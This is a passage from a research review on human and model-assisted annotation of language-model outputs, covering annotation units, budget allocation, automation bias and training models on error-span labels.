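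Counting facts is a weaker substitute. Liu and colleagues explain that a score based only on the share of true claims can reward a short response for saying little. Some methods therefore set a target number of facts and mark down responses that fall short. But a response could reach the target with trivia and still not answer the question.

Missing warnings are even harder to notice, because the user didn't ask for them. Suppose a response recommends bleach for cleaning a bathroom but doesn't warn against mixing it with acidic toilet cleaner, which releases toxic chlorine gas. Every sentence may be true and relevant, and an annotator who doesn't know about the danger won't notice the gap, so someone who does has to put the warning on a checklist. The warning also needs a high weight, because leaving it out matters more than leaving out several tips about brushes. Rubrics such as HealthBench's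 can include items like this and weight them.

### Coherence

Goyal and colleagues found that people agree more about a text's coherence when they mark the places where it breaks down than when they rate the whole text. They studied model-written summaries of books and films, about 35 to 40 sentences long. When three crowdworkers rated the overall coherence of 100 summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was poor, with an alpha of 0.19.

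The researchers also had annotators go through the summaries in segments of two to four sentences, with all the earlier text in view. The annotators marked four types of break: a new character without an introduction, a reference to an unexplained event or object, an abrupt change of scene, and a contradiction. The table gives alpha for the ratings and the marks:

| What annotators had to agree on | Crowdworkers | Experts |
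|---|---|---|
| Overall rating from 1 to 5 | 0.19 | |
| Whether a segment contains a break | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Whether a sentence contains a break | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| Exact words: new character | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Exact words: change of scene | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Exact words: unexplained reference | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Exact words: contradiction | 0.13 | 0.18 |

Training may explain some of the agreement on the marks. The crowdworkers who marked breaks had passed a qualification task and received individual feedback, and the experts were the three researchers. New characters were also the most common type of break and the easiest to agree on, so they account for much of the agreement on segments. Even the experts barely agreed on contradictions, which require the reader to remember an earlier passage.

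The coherence ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the number of language errors (−0.34) than with the number of coherence breaks (−0.26), and hardly at all with abrupt changes of scene. The raters seem to have reacted partly to bad grammar.

Annotators can mark a missing character introduction, because the character's name shows where the introduction should have been. They may be able to mark other omissions in the same way, such as when a recipe says to add "the remaining butter" without having mentioned butter before. Marking works less well when a text has no breaks in coherence but fails as a whole, such as an essay in which each paragraph follows from the last but the conclusion doesn't answer the question. Annotators have to judge the whole text to identify that fault, which may now be more common than breaks, since these summaries came from older models and contained about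 30 breaks each.

### Harm

Annotators can mark some harmful content in the text, such as a slur or a threat. One dataset that Kasner and colleagues use has labels for 18 propaganda techniques, including appeals to authority.

Harm can also come from combining harmless parts. "Pour bleach into the toilet" and "Add an acidic toilet cleaner" are both ordinary cleaning instructions, but together they produce chlorine gas. An annotator who judges each sentence in isolation would pass both. An annotator who sees the full text would notice the danger but have no good reason to mark one sentence rather than the other.

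Whether a response is harmful can depend on the prompt. The same instructions for tracking a phone can help its owner find it or help a stalker follow someone. It therefore makes sense for raters to judge the harm of the whole response together with the prompt, and then mark any passage that causes it. The worst fault should determine the rating, because a dangerous instruction can do harm even if the rest of the response is safe.

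### Tone and style

Editors and writers often object to the same passages but disagree about what is wrong with them. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 people with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by language models. The writers selected each passage they wanted to change, rewrote or deleted it, and chose one of seven categories, such as cliché, purple prose or unnecessary exposition. They made 8,035 edits and used the "Other" category for only ten.

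Three of the writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits per paragraph and the other two about six. The overlap between their selections averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. All three objected to a description of numbers "glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but two called it a cliché and one unnecessary exposition. Both labels are reasonable, so stricter definitions might produce agreement without making the labels more accurate.

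Shaib and colleagues found the same pattern. Between 64% and 80% of the spans in news articles overlapped with another annotator's, depending on the pair of annotators. But kappa for whether a text had a problem with tone was 0.01, and kappa was no higher than 0.18 for any category. The researchers prefer Gwet's AC1, which falls less than kappa when one answer dominates. It was 0.24 for tone and 0.75 for factuality. The overlap figures are not corrected for chance, and long spans overlap easily.

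Overall ratings of style aren't clearly more consistent between raters than span labels. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, one writer's median score for the unedited paragraphs was 7 out of 10 and another's was 2. The writers mostly judged different paragraphs, but a gap this large suggests they applied different standards.

Faults of style seem to add up to some extent. In Shaib and colleagues' data, annotators judged whether a text was slop before marking any spans, and the number of spans they marked had a correlation of 0.63 with that verdict. Tone, relevance and a lack of substance predicted the verdict for news articles, while factual and structural problems were the strongest predictors for short answers.

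Some stylistic faults are visible only across many responses, where software can count them without annotators. Nobody would object to the word "unspoken" in a single paragraph, but Chakrabarty and colleagues found it in about 15% of the paragraphs written by language models. Phrases such as "a sense of" were also far more common in those paragraphs than in published writing.

Tone can also be wrong throughout a response, as when a model replies cheerfully to someone who has just lost a parent. Every sentence is part of the problem, so marking each one would add little to a single label on the whole response. For most stylistic criteria, a team could combine an overall rating with marks on the worst passages, and treat the category of each mark as a suggestion.

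### Long research reports

Long reports are difficult to judge in any unit. To rate the whole report, an annotator must remember a great deal, but labelling every sentence takes a long time and can miss problems that span several sections. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 Automatic Evaluation of LLMs 2 (AEOLLM-2) Task* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest for software that scores such reports. Four AI research systems wrote 640 reports on 40 questions, with a median length of about 9,600 tokens (words or pieces of words).

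The organisers scored each report on four criteria. They treated comprehensiveness, insight and instruction following as "relatively objective". For these, a language model looked up evidence and proposed a score, which a person reviewed and corrected if necessary. The organisers treated readability as subjective, so two people scored it from 0 to 10 without a model's help, and a third stepped in if their scores differed widely.

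Agreement on readability was 0.76, measured as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when annotators give identical scores. This is the reliability of the two annotators' average score. The standard conversion gives a reliability of about 0.61 for a single annotator's scores, which is still respectable for a supposedly subjective criterion.

The four questions would divide the criteria differently. Instruction following and comprehensiveness suit the organisers' procedure, because a reviewer can compare the report with a list of what it should do and contain. Insight is harder to call objective, because it covers the depth of the analysis and the novelty of the views, and a reviewer can't look up whether an idea is deep. The readability score includes a check for logical fallacies and misleading statements, which annotators could mark one by one. Because the score is a weighted sum, good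 layout can offset a misleading statement.

Having a model propose scores in advance saves work, but reviewers may accept a wrong score because it is already there. Some of Riley and colleagues' translators left planted errors in place in a similar situation. Proposed scores also make the contest results harder to interpret. The best software had a rank correlation with the human scores of 0.69 for both comprehensiveness and insight, and 0.52 for readability. The human scores for comprehensiveness and insight started as a model's proposals, so the closer match may partly reflect similarity between models. This can't be the whole explanation, because the best correlation for instruction following, which used the same procedure, was only 0.54.

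For reports of this length, using several units makes more sense than using one for every criterion. Annotators could check factual claims individually, mark breaks in coherence section by section, and use a checklist to judge whether the whole report covers the topic and follows the instructions. Insight and readability would still need an overall rating from someone who has read the entire report.

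### A unit for each criterion

The table applies the four questions to each criterion. "Argument alone" means that reasoning and examples support the choice of unit, but no experiment does.

| Criterion | Suitable unit | Reason | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Claim or sentence, shown in the full response | Annotators can point to each statement and check it | Fairly strong: high agreement in several datasets, but few direct comparisons with whole responses |
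| Grammar | Short span | The fault is local and easy to correct | Weak: annotators often mark different errors |
| Repetition | Short span, plus the earlier passage | The fault exists only in relation to the earlier text | Weak: low agreement, and measured together with grammar |
| Relevance | Whole response, with marks on obvious digressions | A sentence's relevance depends on the question and the rest of the answer | Moderate: one direct comparison, with six physicians |
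| Completeness | Whole response, with a checklist | There is no text to mark | Moderate: good agreement with a list, but no test without one |
| Missing warnings | Whole response, with an expert's checklist | Only someone who knows the danger will notice the gap | Argument alone |
| Coherence | Marked breaks, with the earlier text in view | Readers can point to where they lose the thread | Moderate: much higher agreement than for ratings, though training may have helped |
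| Harm | Whole response together with the prompt | Harmless parts can combine into something dangerous | Argument alone |
| Style | Overall rating, with marks on the worst passages | People object to similar passages for different reasons | Weak: fair overlap on spans, little agreement on categories or overall verdicts |
| Tone throughout a response | Whole response | No single passage contains the fault | Argument alone |
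| Overused words and phrases | Many responses | One use is harmless | Moderate: word counts show the pattern, but nobody compared units |
| Insight in a long report | Whole report | Depth depends on how the analysis fits together | Argument alone |

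## Spending a fixed annotation budget

Few teams can afford to judge every criterion using the unit that suits it best for more than a few dozen responses. They have to decide how much to ask about each response, how many responses to cover and how many people should judge each one.

### Where the time and money go

Annotators first have to read the response, along with the prompt and any source documents. At 240 words a minute, a common reading speed for adults, a 1,000-word response takes about four minutes and a 7,000-word research report takes about half an hour. Reading takes the same time whether the annotator then gives one label or ten. This is consistent with CH-Wang and colleagues' finding that marking spans added only 9% to annotation time.

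Extra labels add little cost when they record something the annotator noticed while reading. They cost more when each one requires new work, such as looking up a fact or, as the physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study did, answering separate questions about every sentence.

Annotators of short texts spend more time deciding than reading. The segments in the first trial of Error Span Annotation (ESA) averaged 18 words, which take about ten seconds to read together with the source, but the median annotation time was 34 seconds. Even with such short texts, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) found in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* that annotation time correlated more with the length of the translation (0.19) than with the number of marked errors (0.04). Both correlations are weak, so most of the variation in time had other causes, such as breaks and differences between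 annotators.

MQM took 49 seconds per segment, and its annotators earned twice the hourly wage of ESA annotators, so each segment cost about 2.9 times as much as with ESA. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM segment can cost up to ten times as much as a plain score from 0 to 100. But plain scores are noisier, so a team needs more of them to tell two systems apart.

Training adds a cost for each annotator. Scarecrow's training course cost as much per worker as 11 annotated paragraphs, so a worker who left after 11 paragraphs cost twice the advertised rate per paragraph. More complex tasks need more preparation. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) spent three weeks training people to extract information from research papers, and each annotator then read between 50 and 138 papers. Hiring fewer people for longer spreads the training cost over more work,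 and annotators get faster with practice, but the results then depend more on a few people's standards.

Checking annotators' work takes a further share of the budget. Zouhar and colleagues included 12 deliberately damaged translations for every 100 segments. At WMT in 2025, all annotators instead judged the same fixed set of translations, so that organisers could compare the annotators directly. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) cite research that found this method more effective than improvised attention checks.

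### How many sentences to label in each response

Suppose a team has ten hours to estimate the average quality of one system's responses. All figures here are invented. Reading a response takes 100 seconds, and scoring one of its sentences from 0 (wrong) to 2 (right) takes another 60. The standard deviation is 0.30 for average quality across responses and 0.45 for sentence scores within a response. The annotator reads each response in full but scores only m randomly chosen sentences.

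Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the number of responses the team can cover is

n = 36,000 ÷ (100 + 60m)

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimate and the system's true average, is

standard error = √((0.09 + 0.2025/m) ÷ n)

The variances 0.09 and 0.2025 are the squares of 0.30 and 0.45. Scoring more sentences per response reduces the effect of only the second variance, while covering more responses reduces the effect of both.

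| Sentences scored per response | Responses covered | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 164 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 129 | 0.035 |
| 6 | 78 | 0.040 |

Scoring two sentences per response gives the most precise average, and scoring three is nearly as good. A team that scored six per response would need about 13.5 hours to match the precision that scoring two gives in ten hours.

The best value of m follows from putting the first formula into the second:

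standard error² = (0.09 + 0.2025/m) × (100 + 60m) ÷ 36,000

When the brackets are multiplied out, two terms depend on m. One is 0.09 × 60m, which grows as the team labels more sentences, and the other is 0.2025 × 100/m, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √(reading cost ÷ label cost × variance within responses ÷ variance between responses)

In the example, the best number of sentences to score per response is √(100/60 × 0.2025/0.09), or about 1.9. If reading a response took 400 seconds instead of 100, the best number would rise to 3.9, because scoring more sentences in each response would leave fewer responses to read. If the sentences within a response were all similar in quality, scoring one would be enough. A team can estimate the four quantities in a pilot by timing a few annotators and having them score several sentences in each of perhaps 30 responses.

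The formula treats the scored sentences as a small random sample of the response. If an answer has only six sentences, scoring all six leaves no uncertainty about its average score, so scoring more sentences is more worthwhile than the table suggests.

Sampling works for ranking systems because the skipped sentences tend to include good and bad ones in roughly the right proportions for every system. It doesn't work when someone needs to find every error. For example, a team that rejects a response for a single error has to score every sentence. A 20-sentence response would take 1,300 seconds, so ten hours would cover only 27 responses.

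### More annotators or more responses

A second annotator has to read the response from the beginning, so a second opinion costs much more than a second label from the same person. Suppose a team can afford J judgements and k people judge each response. If V is the variance between responses and D is the variance caused by disagreement between annotators, then

standard error² = (V + D/k) ÷ (J/k) = (kV + D) ÷ J

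With a fixed number of annotations, the variance of a system's estimated average grows with k, the number of annotators per response, so the best way to estimate that average is to use one annotator per response and as many responses as possible. Each new response averages out some of the disagreement between annotators and some of the differences between responses, while another opinion on the same response averages out only the disagreement. This result assumes that many annotators take part and that each judges all the systems equally often. Otherwise, a strict annotator could make one system look worse.

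Some overlap is still necessary, because a team can't measure agreement unless at least two people judge the same response. The overlap doesn't have to cover every response. In WMT's 2026 data, Kanojia and colleagues found that 19% of segment-system combinations had more than one annotation.

Additional annotators are more useful when individual labels matter, for example in an answer key for testing software. They also help when a single annotator tends to miss errors, as in Scarecrow, or when a team runs out of prompts, for example because experts have written only a hundred.

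Choosing which responses to annotate can save money too. Lavie and colleagues report that WMT's organisers sent annotators only the half of the source texts that systems had translated most differently. Nearly identical translations provide little evidence of which system is better. Average scores on this half don't reflect performance on typical texts, but that matters less for ranking systems.

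### What published studies do

Mei and colleagues examined 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people judged long-form text other than translations. Among papers that gave the numbers, the medians were three annotators and 170 samples. Sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040.

| Reported in the paper | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Number of samples | 85% |
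| Number of annotators | 77% |
| Agreement between annotators | 46% |
| Pay | 29% |
| Any procedure to ensure quality | 22% |
| Statistical measures such as confidence intervals | 9% |
| Power analysis | 0% |

Mei and colleagues counted even a brief mention of an item, yet more than half of the papers reported seven or fewer of the 20 items on the list. Some teams presumably did more than they wrote down.

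A power analysis calculates in advance how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose people compare two systems on 170 prompts, with one vote per prompt and no ties. If one system would win 55% of such votes in the long run, the study has about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 780 prompts. With 170 prompts, the study has an 80% chance only if the better system would win about 61% of votes. A result of "no significant difference" from 170 prompts therefore doesn't show that the two systems are equally good.

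Assigning three annotators to each response may also be a poor use of the money if the aim is only to compare systems. Three annotators judging the same 170 responses make 510 judgements. Collecting one judgement on each of 510 responses instead would take the same reading time and reduce the standard error by 29%, assuming that disagreement between annotators and differences between responses contribute equally to the variance.

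Researchers increasingly use language models to reduce human work. Half of the papers in the survey used one as a judge. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of conference papers about long-form text rose from around 30% to 50%, while the share that also included human evaluation stayed at about 20%.

### Correcting errors that software has marked

Software can do part of the search for errors before a person starts. Zouhar and colleagues had GPT-4 mark probable errors in the translations from the first ESA trial. Professional translators then deleted, changed or added marks and set the overall score themselves.

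| | ESA | ESA with GPT-4's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Seconds per segment | 58 | 52 |
| Seconds per marked error | 71 | 31 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between different annotators' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation between the same annotators' scores, two months apart | 0.22 | 0.49 |

The paper emphasises that the time per marked error fell by more than half, but mainly because GPT-4 supplied most of the marks. The time per segment, which determines the cost, fell by only 10%, since annotators still have to read everything. Riley and colleagues found similar savings when MQM professionals corrected marks made by software, at 12% for Chinese–English and 2% for English–German.

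The higher agreement could matter more than the time saved, since a team needs fewer scores when they are less noisy. Zouhar and colleagues estimate that about 2,000 assisted annotations ranked the systems as consistently as 2,500 unassisted ones. But annotators who see the same marks may agree because the marks influenced them in the same way. GPT-4's marks alone also produced a very consistent ranking, but that ranking could still be wrong.

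Riley and colleagues provide a better test by comparing the corrected marks with those of a reference group of translators, who had reviewed only human annotations. Translators who started from the software's marks agreed with this reference group more than translators who started with no marks did, except for a tie in one comparison. The software's marks therefore seem to have improved the annotations as well as making them more alike.

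Zouhar and colleagues also tested whether a team could skip the segments in which GPT-4 marked no errors, which made up 24% of the total. Translators also marked no errors in 88% of these. Skipping every segment GPT-4 left unmarked and giving it a perfect score would have changed the order of only one pair of systems.

The skipped segments may still have contained errors. In WMT's original MQM annotations, professionals had marked 3.37 errors per segment, more than twice as many as GPT-4 did in this trial. Riley and colleagues' annotators also found many errors that software had missed, adding 1.7 to 2.0 marks for every one it supplied. Skipping segments is therefore a reasonable way to rank systems at lower cost, but it works poorly when the aim is to find errors.

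The software may also favour a related system. A GPT-4 translation system came first in both GPT-4's own evaluation and the assisted human evaluation. It may have been the best system, but Zouhar and colleagues regard the result as a sign of bias and suggest using a different model to mark the errors.

### Whether people accept wrong marks

People who work with an automated system can overlook problems that it does not flag, and they can act on its mistaken advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this tendency "automation bias" and cites evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis.

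To test for the first problem, Zouhar and colleagues damaged some translations and made sure the software left the damage unmarked. Translators with assistance marked the damage in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for those without. However, they scored the damaged version below the original only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for those without. After seeing the software make one of these obvious omissions, assisted translators accepted fewer of its other marks (73% instead of 84%), so they were not approving marks blindly.

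Mistaken suggestions are the more worrying problem, and Riley and colleagues found it even among professionals when they planted false errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied it with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and judged whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the errors.

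Half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They accepted more wrong suggestions than the other half, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, so the extra effort made people more reluctant to reject suggestions without making them less accurate.

The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of wrong digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell, but only 31% of errors they couldn't recognise without understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Participants who had expressed more favourable views of AI a week earlier also accepted more wrong suggestions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference.

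Everyone in the experiment saw suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made without them. Still, the results suggest a team should spend its training time on the rules that annotators find hardest and test those rules with planted errors. Deleting a wrong mark should also take no more effort than keeping it. In Zouhar and colleagues' interface, annotators could change a mark's severity with a click, but had to remove and redraw a mark to move it. Since small shifts don't affect an ESA score, the researchers suggest telling annotators to leave marks that are roughly in the right place.

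### Language models as span annotators

A model can also do the annotation alone, at a small fraction of the price. Kasner and colleagues compared six models with crowdworkers who marked errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other models had written from data. The table gives the cost and time for the crowdworkers and two of the models:

| Annotator | Cost per 1,000 texts | Seconds per text |
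|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | $500 | 129 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $10.50 | 9 |
| o3-mini | $3.60 | 22 |

The best models agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as two crowdworkers agreed with each other. That is a low standard, because the researchers judged fewer than half of the crowdworkers' marks fully correct. They judged 49.5% of the models' marks fully correct in a sample that also included the harder task of finding propaganda techniques. The sample contained equal numbers from each category, so these rates may not apply to a typical set of marks. The models' correct marks had only 51% overlap with the crowdworkers' marks, and 24% when the category also had to match, so the models evidently found problems that the crowdworkers had missed.

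Newer models give mixed results. Almaghout and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on translations, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* tested GPT-5.2 and others on translated exam questions and similar material. The table gives character-level F1:

| Material | Models tested | Models and people | Two people |
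|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2023, MQM | Almaghout and colleagues' four | 0.27–0.39 | 0.43 |
| WMT 2025, ESA | Almaghout and colleagues' four | 0.16–0.18 | 0.43 |
| Translated test questions | GPT-5.2 | 0.48 | Not measured |
| Translated test questions | GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 | Not measured |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini shows how much the choice of model matters. GPT-5.2's score isn't directly comparable with the WMT figures, because the texts differed and only one person annotated each language. The researchers also checked the human marks against the models' proposals, which may have raised agreement slightly. Almaghout and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it low for the three models with downloadable weights. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which probably do better, so a team should test a current model on its own material before deciding.

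Some of the difficulty is technical. When Almaghout and colleagues asked the models for both the text of each error and its position, the position didn't match the text in at least 80% of cases. They solved this by searching for the quoted words, although this can find the wrong place if a phrase occurs twice.

Models may be better at categorizing errors than at finding them. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5 assigned passages of model reasoning to one of eight categories. It matched the majority label of three human annotators on 76% of 84 passages, for a kappa of 0.72, while agreement among the annotators was 0.67. This was a small test on a different task, but it suggests that a project could save money by having people mark error spans and severity, as in ESA, and having a model add the categories afterwards.

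The cost of having crowdworkers annotate 1,000 texts would cover about 139,000 annotated by o3-mini. A sample that large would make the random error tiny, but it wouldn't reduce the error from mistakes that the model makes consistently. In Almaghout and colleagues' data, for example, all four models gave high scores to the translations in the wrong variant of Arabic, although their instructions, like the human annotators', required a zero.

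A team can correct for such mistakes by having people score a random part of what the model scores:

corrected average = model's average over all responses + average of (human score − model score) over the shared responses

If the model consistently scores responses ten points too high, the second term subtracts those ten points. How many human scores this method saves depends on how closely the model's scores track the human ones. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for human scores and 16 for the differences between human and model scores. With model scores for a very large number of responses, the team would need 36% fewer human scores for the same precision, because (16/20)² is 0.64. If the differences vary as much as the human scores, the team would need just as many human scores as without the model.

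## Training models on span labels

Span labels look well suited to training, where the model has to change some words in a response and keep the rest. A team that only wants to rank systems can ignore which words lowered the score. Researchers have used span labels to train reward models, to penalise the marked words directly and to guide rewrites of the response.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

This work began with a question-answering study by Wu and colleagues, who call their method Fine-Grained RLHF. Their dataset, QA-Feedback, pairs questions with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. Many questions have more than one correct answer, such as who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, when the office changed hands. The researchers trained a small language model, T5-large, on 1,000 answers written by people and had it answer about 2,850 more training questions. Fifteen crowdworkers, selected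 by a test, then marked the errors in the model's answers.

Because the workers rarely agreed on exact boundaries, the researchers reduced each highlight to a yes or no for the unit that contained it. Two workers annotated 300 of the answers:

| Error type | Unit | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 0.65 |
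| Incorrect or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 0.7–0.8 |
| Missing information | Whole response | 85% | 0.6 |

The kappas are rough estimates based on how common each error was in the training data. Workers flagged almost half of the sentence parts, up to a third of the sentences and three quarters of the responses. Errors were frequent enough that chance doesn't explain the high agreement.

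The researchers trained one reward model per error type. The first two predict whether each unit contains an error and give it +1 if not and −1 if so. The third gives the whole response a single number for completeness. During training, the language model receives each score at the last token of the unit it refers to:

reward at a token = sum of (weight × score) for every unit that ends there − drift penalty

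The drift penalty keeps the text fluent by growing when the model produces a token that was unlikely under the original model. The usual weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

Take two sentences from the Eiffel Tower answer: "Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower between 1887 and 1889. The tower is 450 metres tall." Suppose the completeness model gives −0.4 because the stairs are missing. Leaving out the drift penalty, the rewards are:

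| Last token of | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × 1 | | 0.80 |
| Sentence 2 | 0.3 × 1 | 0.5 × (−1) | 0.3 × (−0.4) | −0.32 |

The total is 0.48. An ordinary reward model might give the same total, but all of it would arrive at the end. The difference matters because the training algorithm judges each token by the rewards that come after it. With one reward at the end, the tokens in both sentences get credit for 0.48. With separate rewards, the first sentence still gets 0.48, but the second gets −0.32, so the model learns to avoid the false height. (The algorithm also subtracts a running prediction of the reward, which this example ignores.)

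### Does the timing of the reward matter?

The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues tests the effect of reward timing almost in isolation. The same software scored GPT-2's text for toxicity in both conditions. In one, the model received a single reward for the whole text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward, apart from a constant, so they give no extra information about the text's overall toxicity.

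For each prompt, the researchers took the most toxic of four outputs. The average toxicity score of these outputs was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with one reward per text and 0.081 with one per sentence. The sentence-level version also learned faster and wrote more fluent text. The researchers tuned the settings of each version separately, and the software that provided the rewards also measured the results. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a model learns more easily when each reward comes close to the text that earned it. Nobody marked any spans, so the experiment did not test human span labels.

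### How the question-answering model performed

In the question-answering experiment, Wu and colleagues compared their method with training on preferences from the same workers, which had cost about as much per question to collect. People then judged the two trained models' answers to 200 new questions:

| Fine-Grained RLHF against preference training | Better | Tie | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |
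| Overall quality | 30.5% | 45.0% | 24.5% |

The model trained on error marks also made fewer factual errors and wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Preference training reduced factual errors too, but it made irrelevance and repetition worse.

The overall result is much weaker than the results for separate criteria. The percentages amount to 61 wins and 49 losses. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 30% of the time. A lead as large as the one on completeness, 39 wins to 19 losses, would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The method clearly improved the qualities it targeted, but the experiment can't establish that people preferred the answers overall.

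The researchers also report that their completeness model picked the better of two responses 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.2% for the preference model. They take this as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than one specific fault. However, the winners in the two tests were decided differently. People chose the winners in the preference pairs directly. For completeness, the researchers used a formula to calculate which response covered more of the passage sentences that the workers' corrected answers drew on. A model can probably learn a consistent formula more easily than people's varying choices, whatever the criterion.

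### Rewards that compete

Separate rewards can pull a model in different directions. The next table shows what happened when Wu and colleagues left out one reward model at a time. The reward models themselves supplied the quality figures:

| Rewards used in training | Sentence parts without relevance errors | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
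| None (starting model) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 102 |
| All except relevance | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 179 |
| All except facts | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 78 |
| All except completeness | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the Wikipedia passages. The reward formula partly explains this, because each copied sentence is likely to be true and so adds 0.5 to the reward, and it may also raise the completeness score. Only the relevance reward penalizes padding. Without the factual reward, the model answered directly instead of using the passages and made up more information.

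Weighting the rewards gives developers some control. Lowering the relevance weight from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average answer length from 75 to 110 and made the answers more factual and complete but less relevant. However, someone has to choose the weights. When annotators state a preference, they make this trade-off themselves each time. Here, the researchers instead searched for weights that let all three rewards rise during training.

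The relevance model was also the least reliable. It was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The researchers checked 20 of its mistakes, and all 20 involved background information that wasn't a direct answer. Human annotators have the same difficulty when they judge the relevance of single sentences.

### Penalising the marked words directly

A reward model can score new text, but its mistakes affect the model being trained. Zhang, Dadkhahi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from others' mistakes*, instead trained translation models directly on errors that people had marked. They used about 59,000 English–German and Chinese–English translations with MQM annotations from two years of WMT.

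Their method treats three parts of a translation differently. The model learns to imitate the text before the first error in the usual way. For each marked error, training lowers the probability of the span:

loss for an error = −severity weight × log(1 − probability of the whole span)

The weights are the usual MQM penalties, such as 5 for a major error. Training ignores unmarked text after the first error, because the model should rarely reach that text once it has learned to avoid the error.

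Suppose an annotator marked "450 metres" as a major error. If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.6 and then "metres" a probability of 0.95, the span's probability is 0.57 and the loss is 4.2. If the probability of "450" falls to 0.1, the loss drops to 0.5, even though "metres" stays as likely as before. The model can therefore learn which word in the span to avoid. A penalty on every marked word would also discourage "metres", which is a good word to use after a number. This makes the method somewhat tolerant of marks that are a little too wide.

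The experiment's main strength is that it used the same human marks in two ways. For one comparison, the researchers added up the penalties in each translation and built preference pairs from the totals. The table shows results on MetricX, an automatic measure of translation errors on which lower is better:

| Training | English–German | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 4.20 | 4.94 |
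| Imitating all the translations | 3.57 | 4.25 |
| Preference pairs from total error scores | 3.79 | 4.07 |
| Error spans | 2.94 | 4.09 |

For English–German, keeping the error locations worked clearly better than turning the same marks into preferences. For Chinese–English, the two methods tied on MetricX, although the spans did much better on COMET, another automatic metric. When the researchers added human reference translations to the data, the much simpler method of imitating only the references and the error-free translations came close to the error spans, scoring 2.95 for English–German compared with 2.88. No people judged the results, and MetricX was trained on the same WMT annotations.

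For English–German, not training the model to imitate the marked words improved the score by 0.09, penalising those words added another 0.16, and ignoring the text after the first error unexpectedly added the most, another 0.38. That last step only requires the annotator to mark where the first error starts. It didn't improve the score for Chinese–English, and Zhang and colleagues don't have an explanation.

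### Highlights that guide a rewrite

CH-Wang and colleagues used spans in a third way, as instructions for revision. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, answered difficult questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators highlighted what they liked and disliked in 277 of its responses and ticked reasons such as "off-topic" or "too wordy".

The same model then rewrote each response one disliked span at a time, from left to right, so a response with three disliked spans produced a chain of four versions. Each two neighbouring versions became a preference pair, with the later version as the winner, so the texts in a pair differed in only one respect. The 277 responses gave 1,303 pairs.

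This approach doesn't need annotators to mark the same spans. Agreement on spans was negligible, which would be a serious problem for a reward model that had to predict the spans. Here, each person's highlights only have to lead to a better version of the response that person read. The trained model then learns a mixture of the annotators' preferences.

Four people compared the responses of seven models to 40 new prompts, making 263 comparisons in total. The researchers turned the results into Elo scores, a rating system from chess in which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time:

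| Training data | Pairs | Human Elo | 95% interval for the difference from the top model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Imitation of the final rewrites | | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary preferences | 277 | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise pairs, random sample | 277 | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
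| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | |

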